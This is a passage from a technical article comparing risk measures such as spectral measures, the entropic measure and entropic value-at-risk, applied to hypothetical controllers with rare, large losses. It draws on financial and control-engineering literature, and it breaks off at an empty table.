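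A drawback of this sensitivity is that the proportional-hazards weight gives a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing a trillion a score of a million, the same as losing a million for certain. It even gives some losses with a finite mean an infinite score. Suppose a loss is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger level x with probability 1/x². Its mean is 2, but its proportional-hazards score is infinite, because the square root of 1/x² is 1/x, and the area under 1/x from 1 upwards is infinite. The power spectrum gives the same loss a score of no more than 200.

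Acerbi shows that a bounded spectrum gives a finite score whenever the mean is finite. He also defines a sample version, which sorts the observed losses, multiplies them by weights that add up to 1 and increase with the size of the loss, and sums the results. The sample version is coherent for any number of observations, and it converges to the true score if the spectrum is bounded and the mean is finite.

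The choice between a bounded and an unbounded spectrum therefore depends on whether extra concern for rarer harms should ever stop growing. With a bounded spectrum, sufficiently rare harms with the same expected loss rank equally, as they do under CVaR, but the difference between them disappears gradually as they become rarer. Anyone who thinks C is worse than B because a larger disaster is harder to survive would need a reason for that concern to level off at a particular probability.

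### Extra weight only inside the tail

The linear spectrum can also be derived by adding a penalty for inequality among the worst losses. Furman, Wang and Zitikis introduced a measure of this kind, the Gini shortfall. Liu and Wang (2020), in *A Theory for Measures of Tail Risk*, give its formula:

CVaR_α(X) + β · E|X′ − X″|,

where X′ and X″ are two independent draws from the worst α share of outcomes. The second term is zero if all the worst losses are equal, and it grows as they spread out. At α = 1%, two draws from A never differ. Two draws from B differ by 1,000 with probability 18%, for an average difference of 180. With β = ½ the scores are 100 for A and 100 + 90 = 190 for B, exactly as under the linear spectrum. The two measures coincide because the larger of two numbers equals their average plus half the difference between them.

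The measure is coherent only if β is at most ½. Its spectrum runs in a straight line from (1 − 2β)/α at the edge of the worst share to (1 + 2β)/α at the worst outcome. When β exceeds ½, the line starts below zero, and the score could rise even though an engineer has reduced the harm. For example, if β = 1 and an engineer makes a tenth of A's failures harmless, CVaR falls from 100 to 90, but the average difference rises from 0 to 18, so the score rises from 100 to 108.

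In a more general method, Liu and Wang treat the worst α share of outcomes as a distribution in its own right and apply any law-invariant risk measure, called the generator, to it. The result is CVaR if the generator is the mean and VaR if it is the smallest possible loss. Applying CVaR at 10% inside the worst 1% gives CVaR at 0.1%. The method also produces unbounded spectra. For example, applying the proportional-hazards measure inside the worst 1% gives 100 for A, 186 for D, 316 for B and 1,000 for C.

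The tail version of a risk measure is coherent exactly when its generator is. But a subadditive generator can have a tail version that is not subadditive. One such generator is the mean plus β standard deviations, which is subadditive but not monotone. Suppose two independent controllers each lose 1 unit in 1% of runs. The worst 1% of each controller's runs all lose 1, so the standard deviation is zero and each controller scores 1. The worst 1% of their combined runs mostly lose 1 but occasionally lose 2, with a mean of 1.01 and a standard deviation of about 0.1. With β = 20, the pair scores about 3, which is more than the sum of their separate scores, 2.

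They also prove that every coherent measure that depends only on the worst α share of outcomes scores each bounded loss at least as high as CVaR at α. At 1%, such a measure must give A exactly 100, because the worst 1% of A's runs all have the same loss. The other controllers, whose CVaR is also 100, must score at least 100. Such a measure suits an agency that already uses CVaR and wants to be stricter about catastrophes without relaxing its limits anywhere.

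Like CVaR, such measures do not change when outcomes outside the worst share improve. If an engineer removes the losses of 5 from the controller that loses 100 in 1% of runs and 5 in another 10%, the linear spectrum's score stays at 100, but the power spectrum's score falls from 65 to 63 and the proportional-hazards score falls from 11.2 to 10. Liu and Wang defend the narrower focus for bank regulation, where supervisors are concerned with losses on bad days rather than with profits.

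Mixtures of CVaRs have another weakness, because they are averages. A low CVaR at one tail fraction can compensate for a high CVaR at another. Adjusted expected shortfall, which Burzoni, Munari and Wang proposed, doesn't allow this. The user sets a limit on CVaR at every tail fraction at once, and the score is the largest amount by which any of the limits is exceeded:

max over α of { CVaR_α(X) − limit(α) }.

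Suppose the CVaR limit is 100 for tail fractions of 1% or more, 400 from 0.1% up to 1%, and 1,000 below 0.1%. Any score above zero is the capital needed to bring every CVaR within its limit. A scores 0 because it exactly meets the limit at 1%. D and B score 60 and 600 because their CVaRs at 0.1% are 460 and 1,000. C scores 9,000 because its CVaR at 0.01% is 10,000.

The measure is convex, so diversification does not add risk, but its score does not scale in proportion to losses. Doubling all of A's losses raises its score from 0 to 100. This is reasonable for an agency that treats the limits as absolute amounts of harm, because twice the harm may exceed a limit that the original harm did not. The limits can also come from a benchmark, such as A's own CVaRs. In that case, a controller with the same mean as A passes only if it is at least as good as A under second-order dominance, and D, B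 and C all fail.

### What the parameter says about risk aversion

None of this determines which spectrum to use. Acerbi sees no purely financial reason to prefer one, and leaves the choice to the investor's subjective attitude to risk. Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2008), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, turned to utility functions, which economists use to describe such attitudes. In expected utility theory, a function U converts each outcome into a utility, and the utilities are averaged. The Arrow–Pratt coefficient, −U″/U′, measures how sharply U bends, and so how risk-averse a person is. Dowd and colleagues gave the spectrum the same algebraic form as a common utility function and carried over its coefficient.

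This worked fairly well with exponential utility. The spectrum is proportional to e^(−k(1 − u)), so a larger k puts more weight on the worst outcomes. For a standard normal loss, the score rises from 1.08 at k = 5 to 1.945 at k = 25. At k = 100, the four controllers get almost the same scores as under the spectrum 100u⁹⁹. As k falls to zero, the score approaches the mean, which is the right score for a person with no risk aversion. Dowd and colleagues find this limit strange because they expect a sensible measure always to respond to volatility.

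Dowd and colleagues found more problems with spectra based on power utility. For coefficients γ below 1, they used the spectrum γ(1 − u)^(γ−1), which gives a rare event of probability p the weight p^γ. The proportional-hazards measure in the table is the case γ = ½. A larger γ is supposed to mean more risk aversion, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers C's score from 100 to 2.5. For γ above 1, they had to switch to a different formula, γu^(γ−1), such as 100u⁹⁹. As γ rises through 1, the measure therefore becomes less sensitive to risk, equals the plain mean at γ = 1, and then becomes more sensitive again. Dowd and colleagues conclude that such properties seriously undermine measures based on power utility.

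Wächter and Mazzoni (2010), in *Consistent Modeling of Risk Averse Behavior with Spectral Risk Measures*, reply that the paradox comes from the way spectral measures were linked to utility, not from the measures themselves. The theory doesn't justify copying a coefficient from one formula to another because the two look alike. In p^γ, a smaller γ means more risk aversion, and the paradox disappears when γ is read that way.

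Such copying cannot work in general, as an example shows. Under 100u⁹⁹, a certain loss of 1 scores 1 and a 10% chance of losing 5 scores almost exactly 5, so the certain loss is preferable. Suppose instead that each prospect arises with probability only 1% and that nothing happens otherwise. The scores become 0.63 for the loss of 1 and 0.48 for the chance of losing 5, so the ranking reverses. The independence axiom of expected utility rules out this reversal, so no utility function reproduces the ranking. Wächter and Mazzoni instead connect spectra with the dual theory of choice, in which people's attitudes to risk distort the probabilities but not the losses.

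Wächter and Mazzoni also dispute some of Dowd and colleagues' calculations. Dowd and colleagues report that the power measure starts at 0 for γ near 0, rises to a peak and then falls. For a loss spread evenly between 0 and 1, Wächter and Mazzoni derive the exact score 1/(1 + γ), which approaches the worst possible loss, 1, as γ approaches 0 and falls steadily as γ rises. At γ = 0.1 the exact score is 0.909, whereas Dowd and colleagues give 0.514. Their numerical integration divided the quantile levels into 10,000 slices and seems to have left out the last one, where the spectrum becomes infinite. At γ = 0.1 that slice has 0.0001^0.1, or 40%, of the total weight, which matches the gap of about 0.4 between the two scores. At γ = 0.5 it has 1% of the weight, and the reported score of 0.657 is 0.01 below the exact 0.667.

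A similar problem affects their results for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. They report a score of 10.955 under the exponential spectrum with k = 5, but the integral diverges, so the finite number depends on where the numerical grid ends. Both cases show that approximating these measures for rare harms can omit much of the score without any visible sign of error.

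Adding a constant to every loss doesn't change how the risk-aversion parameter affects the score. The weights always add up to 1, so the constant raises the score by the same amount at every value of the parameter. Wächter and Mazzoni use this to refute a more fundamental objection from Dowd and colleagues, who claim in a footnote that a large enough constant could reverse the parameter's effect.

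Brandtner and Kürsten's criticism is harder to dismiss. Researchers often measure the risk aversion in a spectrum φ by its relative steepness, φ′/φ, by analogy with the Arrow–Pratt coefficient. *Decision making with Expected Shortfall and spectral risk measures* (Brandtner and Kürsten, 2015) finds that this coefficient does not measure risk aversion consistently. According to the conference version, *Decision making with Conditional Value-at-Risk and spectral risk measures* (Brandtner and Kürsten, 2014), a person with a larger coefficient may be willing to pay less for insurance, or may invest more in a risky asset, than someone with a smaller one.

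A spectrum's relative steepness can understate how heavily it weights the worst outcomes. The exponential spectrum with k = 1 has a relative steepness of 1 at every quantile, while CVaR's spectrum is flat inside the worst 1%, so its steepness there is 0. But the highest fee worth paying to eliminate controller A's losses, which equals the controller's score, is about 1.6 under the exponential spectrum and 100 under CVaR. Relative steepness doesn't measure the jump in CVaR's spectrum at the 99% quantile, and all of CVaR's extra weight on the worst outcomes comes from that jump.

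Comparing areas under the spectrum avoids the problem. If one measure's g(p) is at least as large as another's for every p, the first measure scores every loss at least as high and can reasonably be called more risk averse. Many pairs of measures cannot be ordered this way. For example, the power spectrum 100u⁹⁹ gives more weight than the measure with g(p) = √p to events with a probability above about one in 10,000, and less weight to rarer ones. Choosing between the two therefore requires deciding at which probabilities caution matters most.

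## When does the entropic risk measure rank a rarer, larger harm as worse?

The entropic risk measure converts each loss with an exponential function, averages the results and converts the average back into a loss:

ρ_θ(X) = (1/θ) ln E[exp(θX)].

When two harms have the same expected loss, the entropic risk measure always scores the rarer, larger one as worse. The gap can be negligible or enormous, depending on how the size of the harm compares with 1/θ, where θ is a positive number the user chooses to express risk aversion. At θ = 0.01, controller A scores 1.7, B scores 314 and C scores 9,079. At θ = 0.001, C still scores 1,164, but A and B score 1.05 and 1.7, close to their mean loss of 1.

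Control engineers call the measure exponential utility. *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria* (Smith and Chapman, 2021) describes it as the classical risk-averse criterion in control engineering, where work on it dates back to 1972.

### A certain loss with the same disutility

Suppose exp(θx) measures how bad a loss of x is, which economists call its disutility. At θ = 0.01, a loss of 0 has a disutility of 1, a loss of 100 has 2.718 and a loss of 1,000 has about 22,026. The loss of 1,000 is ten times as large as the loss of 100 but adds about 12,800 times as much disutility.

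The certainty equivalent of a controller is the certain loss c whose disutility equals the controller's average disutility. It solves exp(θc) = E[exp(θX)], and taking logarithms gives the formula above. At θ = 0.01, controller A's average disutility is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 2.718 = 1.0172, which is the disutility of a certain loss of 1.70. Smith and Chapman describe a certainty equivalent as the most that a rational, risk-averse person would pay for insurance against the uncertain outcome. At this θ, that person would pay up to 1.70 to insure against A's losses and up to 314 to insure against B's.

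Other convex functions also produce certainty equivalents, but with the exponential, a toll of 5 on every trip raises the score by exactly 5, because exp(θ(X + c)) equals exp(θc) times exp(θX). Bäuerle and Shushi (2019), in *Risk management with Tail Quasi-Linear Means*, use earlier work by Müller to show that, among strictly increasing functions, only exponential and linear ones satisfy this translation axiom. Positive homogeneity requires a power function, a logarithm or a linear function. Only a linear function satisfies both axioms, and it gives the plain mean. Any certainty equivalent that responds to risk must therefore break at least one of the two, and the entropic measure breaks homogeneity.

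The entropic risk measure is monotone and convex, and it depends only on the distribution of losses. Föllmer and Weber state that risk measures with these properties never contradict second-order dominance. The exponential curve has no straight stretches, so there are no ties, and the order is A, D, B, C at every θ.

| θ | A | D | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.7 |
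| 0.001 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 1.7 | 1,164 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 10 | 314 | 9,079 |
| 0.1 | 54 | 391 | 931 | 9,908 |

For small θ, exp(θX) is close to 1 + θX + θ²X²/2. Averaging this, taking the logarithm and dividing by θ gives

ρ_θ(X) ≈ E[X] + (θ/2) Var(X).

Controllers A, D, B and C have variances of 99, 243, 999 and 9,999, so the measure separates them as soon as θ exceeds zero. At θ = 0.0001, the mean-variance approximation is good for A, D and B, but it gives 1.5 for C instead of 1.7. At θ = 0.01, it gives 51 for C instead of 9,079. Smith and Chapman warn that the mean-variance reading holds only under limited conditions. Outside them, the measure combines infinitely many moments of the distribution, which makes θ hard to interpret. The approximation is especially poor for rare, large harms because they contribute so much to the higher moments.

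For large θ, the exponential of the largest loss outweighs everything else in the average, and the score approaches the worst case.

### The turning point

For a controller that loses L with probability p and otherwise loses nothing, the score is

(1/θ) ln(1 + p(exp(θL) − 1)).

The behaviour changes where p · exp(θL) equals 1, which means θL = ln(1/p).

Well below this point, the logarithm is almost equal to the small amount added to 1, so the score is about p(exp(θL) − 1)/θ. This is the expected loss pL multiplied by (exp(θL) − 1)/(θL). The multiplier is 1.05 when θL = 0.1 and 1.7 when θL = 1, so 1.7 appears three times in the table, at A, B and C in turn. It reaches 21 when θL = 4.6, as it does for D's loss of 460 at θ = 0.01. That loss accounts for most of D's score of 10, even though θL is still below its turning point of 6.9. The score therefore stays near the expected loss only while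 θL is below about 1.

Well above the turning point, the 1 no longer matters and the score is about

L − ln(1/p)/θ.

The measure is now roughly the full loss minus an allowance for its rarity. At θ = 0.01 the allowance is 691 for B and 921 for C, which leaves scores of about 309 and 9,079. B is only just above its turning point, so the approximation slightly understates its score.

At θ = 0.01, the turning point is a loss of 461 for an event with probability 1%, 691 for 0.1% and 921 for 0.01%. Each step of the rarity test multiplies the loss by ten but adds only 230 to the turning point. With enough steps, the loss passes the turning point however small θ is, and the score then grows almost as fast as the loss. For example, a loss of 100,000 with probability one in 100,000 scores about 98,800. Along the same sequence, scores level off under a bounded spectrum and grow far more slowly under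 the proportional-hazards measure.

Above the turning point, reducing the probability of a failure lowers the score much less than limiting its damage. If an engineer cuts C's probability of failure from one in 10,000 to one in a trillion, the score at θ = 0.01 falls from 9,079 to about 7,240. Limiting the loss to 8,000 at the original probability lowers the score further, to 7,079. The probability would have to fall to about 4 in 10⁴⁴ before C reached its turning point. For losses this large, the measure is almost as insensitive to probability as the worst case.

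When expected losses differ, the choice of θ can decide the ranking. For example, a controller that loses 200 in 0.4% of runs has a mean loss of 0.8, compared with 1 for A. At θ = 0.001, it scores 0.89 and A scores 1.05. At θ = 0.01, it scores 2.5 and A scores 1.7. Above θ ≈ 0.004, the measure ranks the rarer, larger harm as worse even though its mean loss is lower.

Some losses have no finite score at any θ. For example, a loss that exceeds each level x ≥ 1 with probability 1/x² has a mean of 2, but its average disutility is infinite because the exponential grows faster than the probability shrinks. The score is also infinite if the probability is 1/x³ or any other inverse power of x.

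### The unit of harm

Suppose that the certification agency uses θ = 0.01 and records losses in euros. Controller A then needs a deposit of 1.70 euros. If a clerk enters the same losses in cents, A loses 10,000 with probability 1%, which scores 9,539 cents, or 95.39 euros. The general rule is

ρ_θ(λX) = λ · ρ_{λθ}(X),

so multiplying the numbers by λ has the same effect on the ranking as multiplying θ by λ. A change of unit can also reverse a ranking. With losses in euros, the controller that loses 200 in 0.4% of runs scores worse than A at θ = 0.01. With losses in tens of euros and the same θ, A scores worse.

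Users can avoid the error by giving θ a unit, as in 0.01 per euro, and converting it whenever they convert the losses. But θ then sets an absolute amount of harm, 1/θ (here 100 euros), around which the measure begins to depart from the mean. A company might derive such an amount from its budget, but the amount is much harder to justify for an index of harm with an arbitrary scale. Two teams that use the same θ on differently scaled indices may rank the same systems differently. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR), a coherent measure built from the entropic one, removes this dependence on scale.

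The entropic measure's failure to scale in proportion to losses may be an advantage when the damage itself grows, rather than just the units used to record it. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives a financial reason: a large position can be more than proportionally risky if the market becomes less liquid. The same applies to robots that share a fault. If two copies of A fail independently, their combined score at θ = 0.01 is 3.4, exactly twice A's score. If they always fail together, the combined loss is 200 with probability 1%, which scores 6.2. No coherent measure could score the pair above twice A's score, because coherent measures are subadditive.

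### Losses that gains can hide

Herdegen, Khan and Munari (2024), in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses*, turn this objection to exact scaling into a formal property. Their positions can produce gains as well as losses, and a position is acceptable if its score is zero or less. A measure is sensitive to large losses if every position with some chance of a loss is unacceptable at all sufficiently large multiples. A stricter property, sensitivity to losses, makes every such position unacceptable at its original size. They consider this impractical because a company would have to be certain of staying solvent.

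For a positively homogeneous measure, the two properties are equivalent. Multiplying a position by a thousand multiplies its score by a thousand and cannot change the sign, so a measure that rejects the large multiple must also reject the original. If the measure also satisfies the translation axiom, its score is the smallest payment that makes the position acceptable. That payment must equal the largest possible loss, so only the worst-case measure has these properties. Every other coherent measure, including CVaR and the spectral measures, lacks them as long as positions can include gains.

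A machine that earns 0.2 on 99.9% of its runs and loses 1 on the rest shows how this happens. Its worst 1% of runs consists of the 0.1% that lose 1 and another 0.9% that gain 0.2. These average a gain of 0.08, so its CVaR is −0.08, and a negative score means the machine is acceptable. Scaled up a million times, it can lose a million in one run, yet its CVaR is −80,000. The proportional-hazards measure, which separates A, B and C clearly, also gives this machine a negative score at every size. Under the entropic measure at θ = 0.01, the machine is acceptable only while its possible loss is below about 660.

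The test is less severe for convex measures. Herdegen and colleagues show that a convex measure satisfying the translation axiom is sensitive to large losses exactly when ρ(λX)/λ rises to the worst case as λ grows. The entropic measure passes because this ratio equals the score of X at a risk aversion of λθ, and that score approaches the worst case as λ grows.

They also show that a convex measure satisfying a continuity condition is sensitive to large losses exactly when every position that can lose money raises the score of at least one other position when the two are combined. CVaR fails this test too, because by subadditivity, adding the machine above to any portfolio lowers the portfolio's CVaR by at least 0.08, and adding the enlarged machine lowers it by at least 80,000.

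This matters for regulation because a trader could use such positions to raise expected returns without limit and still meet the risk constraint. *Sensitivity to large losses and ρ-arbitrage* (2022) calls this ρ-arbitrage. It argues that regulators can rule it out in advance with a positively homogeneous measure only if the measure is as conservative as the worst case, and it recommends moving beyond that class.

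Herdegen and colleagues argue, in part, that a bank's surplus belongs to its owners, so it should not offset a greater risk to the bank's creditors. The argument is at least as strong when a machine's operator keeps its earnings and bystanders suffer the injuries. The entropic measure only partly addresses this concern, since it still lets gains offset losses that are small compared with 1/θ.

The result does not count against CVaR when comparing A, B, C and D, because none of them ever makes a gain. Herdegen and colleagues prove that CVaR is sensitive to large losses when positions can only lose, and more generally when the expected loss is not negative. They also show how to modify CVaR so that it is sensitive to large losses for positions with gains. The modified measure, adjusted expected shortfall, sets a separate limit on CVaR at each tail fraction and is sensitive to large losses exactly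 when every limit is finite.

### A charge for ordinary variation

The entropic measure also penalises fluctuations that have little to do with catastrophe. For example, a noisy controller whose loss is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 20 makes a small gain on almost half its runs and loses 100 or more in only about one run in 2.7 million. The formula E[X] + (θ/2) Var(X) is exact for a normal loss, so at θ = 0.01 the noisy controller scores 1 + 0.005 × 400 = 3. That is worse than A's 1.7, although A loses 100 in one run out of a hundred. CVaR at 1% ranks A as worse, at 100 against 54 for the noisy controller.

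A larger θ corrects this ranking but creates another problem. A scores higher than the noisy controller only when θ is between about 0.035 and 0.44. At θ = 0.035, B already scores about 803 and C about 9,737, close to their worst cases. A user who wants A's failures to rank as worse than everyday noise must therefore accept that C's score barely depends on how rare its failures are. Above 0.44, the noisy controller scores higher again, because its normally distributed losses have no maximum and its score keeps rising with θ, while A's score cannot exceed 100.

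Whether the penalty for everyday variation is a mistake depends on the application. Someone who has to keep a room at a steady temperature may be willing to give something up for less variation. An agency that licenses dangerous machines probably does not want less everyday variation to offset a higher chance of disaster.

### Changing severities or changing probabilities

CVaR and the spectral measures change how much each quantile counts but leave the losses as they are. The entropic measure transforms the losses and averages the results with the original probabilities. It can also be written as a worst average over altered probabilities, which makes the comparison with coherent measures more direct:

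ρ_θ(X) = max over Q of { E_Q[X] − (1/θ) · H(Q) },

where H(Q) is the relative entropy of Q, a measure of its distance from the original distribution. It is the average of ln(q/p) under Q, where p and q are an outcome's original and altered probabilities. A coherent measure permits some altered distributions and excludes others. The entropic measure permits any reweighting of the possible outcomes but charges for its distance from the original. The best choice of Q multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to exp(θx), where x is the loss.

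At θ = 0.01 this raises A's chance of failure from 1% to 2.7%, B's from 0.1% to 96% and C's from 0.01% to almost 100%. For B, the altered average loss is 957, and subtracting the charge of 643 leaves the score of 314. CVaR at 1% multiplies all three probabilities by 100, which makes only A certain to fail. The entropic measure therefore makes failure most likely in C, the rarest case, while CVaR makes it most likely in A, the least rare. They differ because the entropic weight depends on the size of a loss, whereas a spectral weight, such as CVaR's, depends on the loss's rank among the outcomes.

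Under the power spectrum, the ranking of two prospects can reverse when both become less likely by the same factor. The entropic ranking never reverses this way, because it compares average disutility, and adding the same chance of no loss to both prospects cannot change which average is larger. Unlike entropic rankings, spectral rankings do not depend on the unit of harm.

Smith and Chapman compare exponential utility with CVaR from an engineer's point of view. In their teaching example, a designer sets an input u before a random disturbance w occurs, and the cost is u² + (w + u)². The disturbance has mean 0 and variance 1, with its more extreme values on the negative side. Setting u = 0 gives the lowest mean cost of 1. Raising u to 0.25 protects somewhat against the extreme disturbances. It lowers the variance of the cost by 0.25 but raises the mean to 1.125. A designer who gives variance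 a fixed weight will choose a value between these two. A designer who minimises CVaR also chooses a nonzero u, but the best u is different for each tail fraction.

They prefer CVaR's parameter because a share of the worst outcomes is precisely defined. The parameter θ expresses an exponential aversion to large losses in general, and acts as a simple penalty on variance only when the approximation holds. CVaR also needs no utility function and keeps the physical unit of the loss. Exponential utility transforms every possible outcome, while CVaR depends only on the upper tail. They think the main advantage of exponential utility is that it makes controllers far easier to compute.

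They conclude that CVaR suits stormwater systems, where regulations specify events such as the 100-year storm and engineers measure overflow by volume. Exponential utility seems better suited to indoor heating and cooling, where performance means comfort and an office can close during a rare breakdown.

Smith and Chapman also mention a belief that large, infrequent sewer overflows cause disproportionate ecological damage compared with smaller, more frequent ones, which complicates the stormwater recommendation. If the belief is true, volume is a poor measure of the damage, and so is CVaR computed from volume, because it gives equal weight to every cubic metre of overflow within the tail. Transforming severities is the natural way to represent disproportionate damage. The exponential is only one possible transformation, and ecological evidence would have to determine the right one.

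### The exponential inside the tail

Bäuerle and Shushi combine the two approaches in the tail quasi-linear mean. It first restricts attention to the worst share of outcomes and then computes a certainty equivalent there:

U⁻¹( E[ U(X) | X ≥ VaR_α(X) ] ),

where U is an increasing function and U⁻¹ converts its average back into a loss. A linear U gives CVaR. With U(x) = exp(θx), the result is (1/θ) ln E[exp(θX) | X ≥ VaR_α(X)], which they call the tail conditional entropic risk measure. It approaches CVaR as θ falls to zero, and the ordinary entropic measure as the tail grows to include every outcome.

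Bäuerle and Shushi define the measure for continuous losses. The table's values for the four controllers include only enough harmless runs to fill the worst 1%, as CVaR does, and use θ = 0.01.

| Measure | Noisy controller | A | D | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic | 3 | 1.7 | 10 | 314 | 9,079 |
| CVaR | 54.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Entropic within the tail | 54.5 | 100 | 245 | 770 | 9,539 |

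The tail version ranks A above the noisy controller, as CVaR does, and still distinguishes all four original controllers. For small θ it is about CVaR plus θ/2 times the variance within the tail, so it penalizes variation only among the worst outcomes. Bäuerle and Shushi prove that it is never below CVaR when U is convex, so replacing CVaR with it would not relax any limit.

They expect the exponential version not to be convex in general, and prove convexity only for losses that rise and fall together. A short argument suggests that this restriction is unnecessary. Among all events of probability α, the one containing the worst outcomes gives the highest average of exp(θX), so the measure equals the largest entropic score conditional on any such event. Each of these scores is convex, so their maximum is too. Diversification therefore does not add risk under this measure, just as it does not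 under the ordinary entropic one.

In one of their applications, an insurer has a fixed budget for reinsurance, and the price of a contract is proportional to the average amount the reinsurer will pay. For every strictly convex U, including the exponential, the best contract covers all of the loss above a fixed level, provided the budget is not too large. This caps what the insurer can lose, at a level that depends on the budget but not on U. With a linear U, which gives CVaR, every permitted contract that spends the budget on losses beyond VaR lowers the score by the same amount, so the cap has no advantage over a contract that reduces moderately severe losses and leaves the insurer with much of the largest ones.

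When the exponential is applied only to the tail, the measure still depends on the unit of harm. At θ = 0.001 the tail version scores A at 100, D at 108, B at 159 and C at 5,399, so B is now only slightly worse than A. Bäuerle and Shushi prove that CVaR is the only coherent member of the family, for the same reason that the mean is the only coherent certainty equivalent. The tail version is also still infinite for losses whose probability shrinks only as an inverse power of their size, because the outcomes that make the average infinite are all in the tail.

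## Can exponential weighting be made independent of the unit of harm?

Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) keeps the exponential weighting of the entropic measure but sets θ separately for each loss distribution. Changing the unit of harm then multiplies every score by the same factor and does not change the ranking. *Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid, 2012) introduced EVaR as a coherent measure. At α = 1%, the EVaR scores are 100 for A, 344 for D, 748 for B and 5,741 for C. However, EVaR is infinite for many losses with heavy tails.

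### From a probability bound to a risk measure

EVaR comes from the Chernoff bound, which uses the average of exp(θX) to limit the chance of a large loss. A quantity that is never negative can reach k or more with a probability of at most its average divided by k, because otherwise those occasions alone would push the average higher. Applying this to exp(θX), with k = exp(θm), gives

P(X ≥ m) ≤ E[exp(θX)] / exp(θm) for every θ > 0.

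Now set the right-hand side equal to α and solve for m:

m = ρ_θ(X) + ln(1/α)/θ,

where ρ_θ is the entropic measure. The chance of losing m or more is at most α, so m is an upper bound on VaR. Every θ gives such a bound, and EVaR is the lowest of them:

EVaR_α(X) = min over θ > 0 of { ρ_θ(X) + ln(1/α)/θ }.

For controller B at α = 1%, the sum in braces is 4,607 at θ = 0.001, 774 at θ = 0.01 and 977 at θ = 0.1. The second term is large when θ is small, and the first term approaches the worst case as θ grows. The minimum is 748, at θ = 0.008.

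For controller A, the sum keeps falling towards 100 as θ grows, so no finite θ minimises it, and EVaR is the limit. *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces* (Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler, 2017) shows that this happens exactly when the worst possible loss has a probability of at least α. EVaR then equals that loss, so, like CVaR, it gives 100 both to A and to a controller that loses 100 on every run.

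### A different θ for each distribution

If the clerk at the certification agency again enters losses in cents, dividing θ by 100 multiplies both terms of the sum by 100, so the minimum is also 100 times as large. B's best θ changes from 0.008 when losses are in euros to 0.00008 when they are in cents, without anyone having to convert it. The controller that loses 200 in 0.4% of runs previously ranked above or below A depending on the unit. It now scores 179 in euros against A's 100, and the ratio is the same in any other unit.

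The best θ for C is about 0.00095. Multiplying it by the size of the loss gives 9.5, just above C's turning point of 9.2 under the entropic measure. For B, the product is 8.0 and the turning point is 6.9. The minimisation puts θ near the turning point in both cases, whereas a fixed θ can be far too small for one controller and far too large for another.

This also resolves the conflict over the noisy controller, which no fixed θ could score below A without scoring C close to its worst case. *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017) gives the EVaR of a normal loss as the mean plus √(2 ln(1/α)) standard deviations. At 1% that is 3.03 standard deviations, compared with 2.67 for CVaR. The noisy controller, with mean 1 and standard deviation 20, therefore scores about 62, well below A. C's score still depends on the probability of its failure, and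 would fall from 5,741 to about 4,600 if that failure became ten times rarer.

A drawback of exact scaling is that EVaR cannot penalize shared faults more than proportionally. Two copies of A that always fail together score 200, exactly twice A's score, whereas the entropic measure at θ = 0.01 gave them almost four times A's score. Two copies that fail independently score only 128 under EVaR. The independent case is easy to compute because the average exponential of a sum of independent losses is the product of their average exponentials. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti point out that portfolios of independent assets are therefore tractable under EVaR, but not under VaR or CVaR.

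Like every coherent measure except the worst case, EVaR lacks sensitivity to large losses when positions can include gains, but it is much stricter than CVaR. The machine that earns 0.2 on most runs and loses 1 on 0.1% of them had a negative CVaR, but its EVaR is 0.7, so an agency using EVaR would reject it. The machine becomes acceptable only if its chance of a loss falls below about 7 in 10¹⁴, and it is then acceptable at every size.

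### Replacing a price with a budget

The entropic measure is the largest average harm over all altered probabilities, after subtracting 1/θ times the relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, from each average. This divergence is the average, under the altered probabilities, of the logarithm of the factor by which each probability changes.

EVaR replaces the charge with a fixed budget:

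EVaR_α(X) = max of E_Q[X] over all Q with KL(Q) ≤ ln(1/α).

Substituting the entropic measure's worst-average form into the definition of EVaR shows where the budget comes from. The sum to be minimised becomes

max over Q of { E_Q[X] + (1/θ) · (ln(1/α) − KL(Q)) }.

If Q exceeds the budget, the last bracket is negative, and a small enough θ makes the penalty arbitrarily large. Minimising over θ therefore removes any advantage from exceeding the budget. Ahmadi-Javid proved the equivalence for bounded losses in the original paper and extended it in *Addendum to: Entropic Value-at-Risk* (2012) to every loss whose average exponential is finite for all θ.

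Putting all the probability on an event of original probability α multiplies the probability of each outcome in that event by 1/α. The divergence is then ln(1/α), which exactly equals the budget, so A, which fails in exactly 1% of runs, scores its full loss of 100.

The budget form also gives a short proof that EVaR is never below CVaR at the same α. CVaR allows any distribution that multiplies each probability by at most 1/α. The logarithm of each factor is then at most ln(1/α), so the average logarithm is too, and the distribution also fits EVaR's budget. EVaR therefore takes its maximum over a set that includes every distribution CVaR allows.

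EVaR can respond to losses outside the worst share because the larger set includes small changes to every outcome. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti prove that any improvement lowers EVaR as long as the worst loss has a probability below α, but the reduction can be very small. For the controller that loses 1,000 in 0.05% of runs and 5 in another 10%, eliminating the losses of 5 halves the mean but lowers the EVaR of 688 by only about 0.16.

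EVaR depends less on the choice of α than CVaR does. Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler show that when losses are never negative, lowering α multiplies EVaR by at most the ratio of the new budget to the old one. Moving from 1% to 0.01% doubles the budget, so any controller's EVaR can at most double. Controller C's EVaR rises from 5,741 to 10,000, while its CVaR rises from 100 to 10,000.

### Three budgets compared

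CVaR and EVaR belong to a family of risk measures that reweight the original probabilities but limit the divergence from them. Fröhlich and Williamson describe each member by a function f(z), the penalty for multiplying an outcome's probability by z. The divergence is the average of f(z) under the original probabilities, and the score is the highest average loss under any reweighting that stays within the limit.

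For CVaR, f(z) is zero up to z = 1/α and infinite beyond it. For chi-squared divergence, f(z) = (z − 1)², and for KL divergence, f(z) can be z ln z. The table uses budgets just large enough to put all probability on a 1% event: a cap of 100 on z, a chi-squared budget of 99 and a KL budget of ln 100, or about 4.605. The earlier comparison used a much smaller squared-change budget that counted only upward changes.

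| Budget | A | D | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
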